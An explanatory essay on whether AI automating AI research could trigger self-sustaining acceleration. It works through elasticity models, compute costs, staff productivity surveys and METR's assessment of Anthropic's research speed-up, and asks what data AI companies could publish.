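Davidson and colleagues ran a simple simulation, calibrated to trends in AI progress, in which AI does all software research and 5 per cent of research tasks in other sectors. The simulation reaches a singularity within six years. They find that human-only tasks and other bottlenecks don't overturn this result, provided that task automation advances fast enough.

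The scenario starts from the demanding assumption that software research is completely automated, and the six years begin only once this is true. The proviso about bottlenecks also matters a great deal, because it requires AI systems to keep taking over tasks that people still do, including whatever makes up the other 95 per cent. The date depends on trends from years when companies were rapidly increasing their spending.

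Continuing those trends would take a lot of money. By Ho and Whitfill's figures, OpenAI's compute spending grew about 3.7-fold a year. At that pace, a company spending $1 billion a year would be spending about $2.4 trillion a year six years later. If each dollar of chips needed as much electricity as before, power use would also grow about 2,400-fold. Cunningham and colleagues name power, capital and the growth of the wider economy as possible limits on compute.

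A proponent could answer that AI would enlarge the economy that pays for the chips, but that depends on what the systems can do. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish *narrow* capabilities, such as finding algorithmic improvements, from *broad* ones that are valuable across the economy. AI systems might improve greatly in narrow capabilities without improving much in broad ones. The software loop would then speed up while the economic loop contributed little, and companies would have to rely on investors' money to keep buying chips.

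According to *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), sharing improvements can make a whole research community self-amplifying even when no single organisation is. Suppose a one per cent gain at one of four companies leads to a further 0.6 per cent gain at that company and 0.2 per cent at each of its three rivals. On its own, the company would see its gains shrink with each round, but the combined further gain is 1.2 per cent, so progress across the four compounds. As a real example of borrowing, Ho and Whitfill cite residual connections, a technique language models use that owes much to computer vision.

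Each pass through these loops still takes time, and a pass that requires new chip factories and power stations takes years. If a singularity came within six years, there would be time for only a few rounds of construction. For most of that period, companies would rely on the software loop, with roughly the compute they had already bought or ordered.

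## How much more capable models add to research

When new chips take years to arrive, the software feedback loop depends on how much each better model adds to the research behind the next one. The condition r > 1 generously assumes that doubling algorithmic efficiency doubles research effort. Cunningham and colleagues replace this assumption with a quantity that has to be measured. In a note for METR, two of them, Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham, call the effect of better AI models on algorithmic progress the most uncertain relationship in their model.

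### Three numbers and a threshold

Their condition for self-sustaining acceleration multiplies three elasticities:

r × u × v > 1

Here r is the return to research. The *effort response*, u, is the percentage rise in research effort that a one per cent rise in capability brings. The *capability response*, v, is the percentage rise in capability that a one per cent rise in algorithmic efficiency brings. A one per cent gain in efficiency therefore raises capability by v per cent, which raises research effort by u × v per cent, which in the long run raises efficiency by r × u × v per cent. Growth accelerates if r × u × v is greater than 1. When u × v equals 1, this condition becomes r > 1.

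For their calculations, Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score per model that Epoch AI combines from many benchmarks. They define capability so that u is roughly the proportional rise in research effort for each extra ECI point. Another scale would change u and v but not their product.

They estimate v at about 6.5 from how ECI scores rise with training compute across models, so doubling the compute adds about 4.5 points. They assume that doubling algorithmic efficiency adds the same. They estimate r at 1 because efficiency has roughly tripled each year while research staff and compute have also roughly tripled.

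If r is 1 and v is 6.5, u must exceed 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 15 per cent per ECI point. On fixed training compute, gaining a point takes about 15 per cent more algorithmic efficiency, which at r = 1 takes the same increase in research effort. Each point provides enough extra effort to gain the next if it raises research effort by at least that much. For example, Claude Opus 4.8, a model from Anthropic, scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have met the condition if switching to the newer model had made its research 15 per cent more productive.

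Cunningham and colleagues then estimate how much each point has raised productivity. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 together with its coding agent, Claude Code. At that time, studies had not established that AI made engineers faster. By April 2026, staff at Anthropic said Claude made them four times as productive, according to the system card for Claude Mythos Preview (a *system card* is a developer's published document on a model's abilities and risks). Going from no speed-up to a fourfold one over 16 points works out at about 9 per cent per point, compounded.

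That is below the threshold, so Cunningham and colleagues conclude that AI progress was not in self-sustaining acceleration over this period. The feedback is still substantial. Multiplying the three numbers gives a loop strength of about 0.56, so a one-point gain from outside the loop leads to a further 0.56 points, then 0.31, then 0.18, and so on, for a total of about 2.3 points. If the loop kept that strength, capability growth would eventually settle at about 2.3 times its rate without feedback.

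### Why neither percentage is firm

Whitfill and Cunningham call the calibration "very loose" and a first draft. The 15 per cent threshold depends on r, and the value of 1 comes from a 2024 estimate of algorithmic progress. Their paper lists another estimate, by Anson Ho of Epoch AI, that efficiency improves tenfold a year when every stage of development is counted. If research effort still tripled each year, r would be about 2.1 and the threshold would fall to about 7 per cent, below their 9 per cent estimate of u. But OpenAI's hundredfold increase in the share of research compute going to coding agents suggests that research effort has lately grown much faster than threefold a year, which would lower r and raise the threshold.

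The value of v also has a weakness, because it assumes that better algorithms and more training compute are interchangeable, although Gundlach and colleagues found that algorithms had improved faster for the largest models than for small ones. Cunningham and colleagues suggest a possible way round this problem. Researchers may have found large-scale methods mainly because they expected compute to grow, and might look for different methods if they knew they were short of it.

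The 9 per cent figure is even more doubtful. It relies on a reported fourfold speed-up, which Cunningham and colleagues think is very likely too high. It also combines that speed-up, reported for Mythos Preview, with the ECI score of a different model, Opus 4.8. And it treats a gain in staff output as a gain in total research effort, although labour is only one input to research.

An average over 16 points can also hide a recent change. Cunningham and colleagues think the effort response is probably rising, because the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 did far more for research than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. If the first 8 of the 16 points added nothing and the last 8 brought the whole fourfold gain, the effort response over the last 8 would be about 19 per cent, above the threshold, while the average would still be 9 per cent. They therefore do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the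 near future.

### What staff report and what trials find

The evidence for "no speed-up" in early 2025 includes a randomised trial by METR. Sixteen experienced open-source developers worked on 246 tasks in software projects they knew well, and METR randomly chose whether they could use AI on each task. They took 19 per cent longer when AI was allowed, but afterwards believed it had made them about 20 per cent faster. The trial is far out of date as a measure of AI tools, but it is still a good reason to distrust people's estimates of their own speed-up.

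Most of the later evidence consists of such estimates. In a survey that METR published in May 2026, technical workers put their gains from AI at 1.4 to 2 times. The fourfold figure at Anthropic was the median answer in a March poll of 130 research staff, according to gentic.news, a news summary site. The two groups did different work and could use different models, so both answers could be right. Cunningham and colleagues say the sizes of the estimates are hard to interpret but the upward trend is clear.

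Counts of output have the opposite problem, since they are objective but measure the wrong thing. Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the company, argued in May that AI had become good enough to automate a major component of AI research, citing systems that write code and help to test it (Clark 2026, *Import AI 455*). But The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review of this code has become the constraint. If writing code took half of an engineer's time and became eight times as fast, while everything else took as long as before, the engineer would work only about 1.8 times as fast overall.

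Anthropic has also tried to measure judgement by comparing the next step a model proposed in a research session with the one a person chose. The models of 2025 proposed a better step than the person about half the time, and Mythos Preview did so 64 per cent of the time in April 2026. This bears on the objection that AI can carry out research but can't direct it. However, choosing a good next step in a session that a person has set up is easier than choosing which problem to work on.

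### How much research AI leads

Two companies have published measures of how much of their research AI does. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI said its research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday in mid-August 2026. If an agent's workday were as productive as a person's, OpenAI would have about four times the research labour that its staff alone supply. The company also said it had met its goal of an "automated research intern", which carries out well-defined tasks under human direction.

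Anthropic's index uses the company's own models to rate how large a part Claude plays in each piece of its AI research. The share that Claude "leads", with people supervising, rose from under 1 per cent in February 2026 to 26 per cent in August. The pace of progress did not rise in proportion. Anthropic had not found a sustained doubling of its pace, and in its September system card for Claude Opus 5.5 it estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times.

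The two findings are compatible, because a project that Claude leads still needs people to supervise it and compute to run its experiments, and the projects that people hand over first may be the least important. The index can't stand in for b, the automated share in Aghion and colleagues' model, because b counts work that machines do without people. If it could, a share of 26 per cent would produce self-sustaining acceleration on fixed compute only if r were above 3.8.

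### Why Naam finds a larger gap

Ramez Naam argued in 2014 that designing minds gets steeply harder. In September 2026 he used data from the laboratories to argue, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, a guest post on the blog Noahpinion, that the self-improvement loop would need to be roughly five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. Cunningham and colleagues' two percentages imply that it would need to be only about 1.8 times stronger.

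Naam's main evidence is OpenAI's record of research tasks that its models completed with and without human help. On tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes, the models succeeded without help 86 per cent of the time. Over the first seven months of 2026, they succeeded 80 per cent of the time on tasks of about 15 minutes, and July's results were similar to the average. METR estimated that Mythos Preview could succeed on 80 per cent of benchmark coding tasks that take people three hours. Naam uses GPT-5.6 Sol's ECI score to estimate a length of about four hours for that model, 16 times what OpenAI observed in its own research. He acknowledges that the two sets of tasks differ.

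These figures are strong evidence that AI systems could not yet run research alone. They are weaker evidence about the effort response, which includes help given to people. A researcher whose assistant needs correcting every 15 minutes may still get far more done than one without an assistant.

Even so, Cunningham and colleagues' own condition implies a gap as large as Naam's if the effort response is estimated more cautiously. Ho and Whitfill guessed that labour accounts for about a third of research and compute for the rest. On that guess, each 1 per cent increase in labour raises research effort by only about a third of a per cent. A fourfold gain in labour then raises effort by a factor of about 1.6, and the effort response falls from 9 per cent per point to about 3.

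Cunningham and colleagues also describe a method that doesn't rely on staff estimates. Older research on trading training compute against inference compute suggests that a model one ECI point better is worth about 15 to 30 per cent more copies of the original model. If an input's elasticity equals its share of spending, as Ho and Whitfill also assumed, and a tenth of research spending goes on running AI researchers, one per cent more AI labour adds about 0.1 per cent to research effort, and one ECI point adds 1.5 to 3 per cent. The tenth is only an example, since no company has published the share. The table compares the estimates, all with r at 1 and v at 6.5.

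| Basis for the effort response | Effort gained per ECI point | How many times stronger the loop must be |
|---|---|---|
| Fourfold staff speed-up, applied to all research | 9% | 1.8 |
| Twofold staff speed-up, applied to all research | 4.4% | 3.6 |
| Fourfold staff speed-up, applied to a third of research | 2.9% | 5.3 |
| AI researchers take a tenth of research spending | 1.5–3% | 5–10 |

Most of the difference between the two gaps thus comes from the figure for the effort response. Cunningham and colleagues' gap is small because they start from a speed-up they consider too high and count all of it as research effort.

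The spending method may instead understate the value of AI researchers. If companies have only begun to learn what AI researchers can do, they may be buying much less of this labour than would pay off. The hundredfold growth at OpenAI in six months fits that explanation. The method also implies that the effort response rises with AI researchers' share of research spending. If a model one point better is worth 30 per cent more copies, the loop would become self-sustaining once that share reached about half. If it is worth 15 per cent more, the loop would fall slightly short of sustaining itself even if AI researchers took the whole budget.

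### A doubling of pace inside Anthropic

According to Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, Naam also argued that there was no sign yet of faster progress. Two months later, METR published evidence of faster progress at one company, Anthropic. METR staff had spent 11 weeks, from August to October 2026, examining the company's internal data on unreleased models, training compute and staffing, and interviewing about 15 employees.

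METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice the pace of March 2024 to October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives the plausible range as 1.3 to 3 times. On Anthropic's version of the ECI, the speed-up since October 2025 was 1.9 times, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speed-up, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of it.

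Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when one includes models from other companies. The estimate also depends on models that outsiders can't test. The blogger thezvi, who considers the situation grim, accepts in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at public models could reasonably argue that the pace had not changed, apart from one jump at Mythos. METR itself warned that growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later pace look faster.

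If the doubling is real, algorithmic progress must have more than doubled in speed. Suppose that before October 2025 algorithmic efficiency tripled each year and training compute grew 4.5-fold, in line with the estimates Cunningham and colleagues use. Algorithms then supplied about 42 per cent of the growth in capability. For capability to grow 1.9 times as fast while compute kept growing at the same rate, algorithmic progress (including better data) would have to become about three times as fast.

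This doesn't show whether the loop is self-sustaining. With r at 1, a loop of constant strength 0.47 would eventually settle at 1.9 times the pace without feedback. A loop with a strength above 1 would also reach that pace but keep accelerating. Distinguishing the two would require seeing whether the speed-up stays near two or keeps growing while staff and compute grow at their old rates. METR saw no significant bottleneck that would stop further progress over the next 12 months, but it had changed its mind about possible bottlenecks several times during the assessment and was not confident.

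Anthropic's staff gave much higher numbers in informal polls. Those who used its most capable internal model put their productivity at about 12 times what it would have been without AI, double what they had reported with Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that the effort response would exceed the threshold if research effort doubled over fewer than about 4.5 ECI points. But METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, because people answered with little thought and a gain for one person doesn't speed up the whole company equally. Individuals reported a twelvefold gain, compared with a doubling for the company.

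METR's separate *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from its mid-July models was low, but also considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. Several forecasters brought forward their dates for advanced AI after the assessment. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, thezvi partly criticises this reaction because Anthropic and OpenAI had been reporting similar things for months. Revisions based on the assessment are not further evidence of acceleration, since they draw on the same scores.

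### Gains on tasks that are easy to check

Much of the measured progress is on tasks with clear answers, and METR warned that its index might overstate improvement in other work. In Cunningham and colleagues' model, only narrow capability, the kind that improves algorithms, contributes to the software feedback loop.

Whether broad capability also accelerates depends on how well efficiency gains keep carrying over to it. Suppose the loop's total elasticity is 1.2, which is enough for algorithmic efficiency to accelerate. If each one per cent gain in efficiency weakens the carry-over to broad capability by 0.3 per cent, the total elasticity for broad capability is 0.9, and its growth slows.

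Naam expects machines to become far better than people in fields such as formal mathematics and parts of programming, where software can generate unlimited practice problems and check every answer. He doesn't expect this ability to appear automatically in other fields. In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Reed (2026) also disputes the common inference that superintelligence in every field would soon follow the automation of AI research. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being reliable once people make it a target.

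Uneven ability could also stall the loop itself. In another of Cunningham and colleagues' models, AI can improve only some of the algorithms needed to train a model. If two necessary processes each use half of the compute, and AI makes one of them a hundred times as efficient, the total falls from 100 units to 50.5. Overall efficiency has not quite doubled, and further work on the improved process can save at most another 0.5 units. Cunningham and colleagues call such an episode a "growth spurt". They expect AI to help most where checking takes few resources, such as making a finished model run faster, and least where it takes many, such as designing a new kind of network.

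An experiment that METR published in July 2026 fits this pattern. AI agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that programmers compete to train quickly. From interviews with contributors, METR estimated that each one per cent improvement costs about $2,500 in human labour. Agents found their first improvements much more cheaply, but their performance roughly levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run. The curve of agents' performance against spending comes from a single run, so it is weak evidence. If it holds more widely, companies would gain little by buying more AI labour of the same quality, and the effort response would depend on models becoming better at finding difficult improvements.

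AI's ability to judge its own results also matters. Der Spiegel (2026) reports that Anthropic's developers still have to check AI-written code line by line, and warns that a system that can't tell whether its latest change is good may stop after one round. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, whom Noahpinion quotes, is more optimistic because he thinks AI research resembles mathematics, where AI went within a few years from failing at four-digit addition to, by his account, solving one of the Millennium Prize problems. Persistence and many easy improvements might carry AI research a long way too. But a proof is either valid or not, while researchers may need an expensive full-scale run to learn whether a training method works.

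Narrow progress might also spread. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of a system that, while trying to raise a benchmark score, discovers a way for models to learn from far fewer examples. That would help in fields with little data, so a narrow acceleration could quickly become a broad one. Little of this progress had reached the wider economy by early 2026. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine in ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years.

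### What the companies could publish

Cunningham and colleagues list measurements that they think AI companies could make and share. The table shows the ones most directly relevant to the condition.

| Quantity | What outsiders have | What the authors ask for |
|---|---|---|
| Growth of algorithmic efficiency | Estimates from 3-fold to 10-fold a year | Training compute of models released since 2024 |
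| Research staff | Total headcount | Numbers by seniority, with researchers and engineers separate |
| Compute for experiments | Its share of compute at a few companies | Spending by research area over time |
| Compute for running AI researchers | Nothing | Spending by research area over time |
| Effect of better models on research | Staff surveys and benchmarks | Randomised trials of what extra capability adds |

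Randomised trials inside a company would be expensive, so the authors also propose a cheaper substitute, asking managers to estimate how much more progress their teams would make with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with both. The answers would show whether compute limits what extra AI labour can add, though they would have the same faults as other self-reports. The authors would also like results for AI systems working alone on real training problems, because benchmark tasks are usually tidier.

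METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that researchers at both organisations were uncertain how to interpret much of it. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied that many of METR's conclusions matched his own but that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up research. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that he defended the redactions by saying that details of the speed-up were commercially sensitive and might give rivals a "roadmap" for going faster. He promised Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks.

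McCandlish's objection is strong for the methods behind the speed-up but weaker for totals such as the share of research spending that goes on running AI researchers. A rival would learn little from that share about how to train a model, but knowing it would considerably narrow the estimates of the effort response. By the spending method, each ECI point would add less than 1 per cent to research effort if the share were 2 per cent, and between 6 and 12 per cent if it were 40 per cent.
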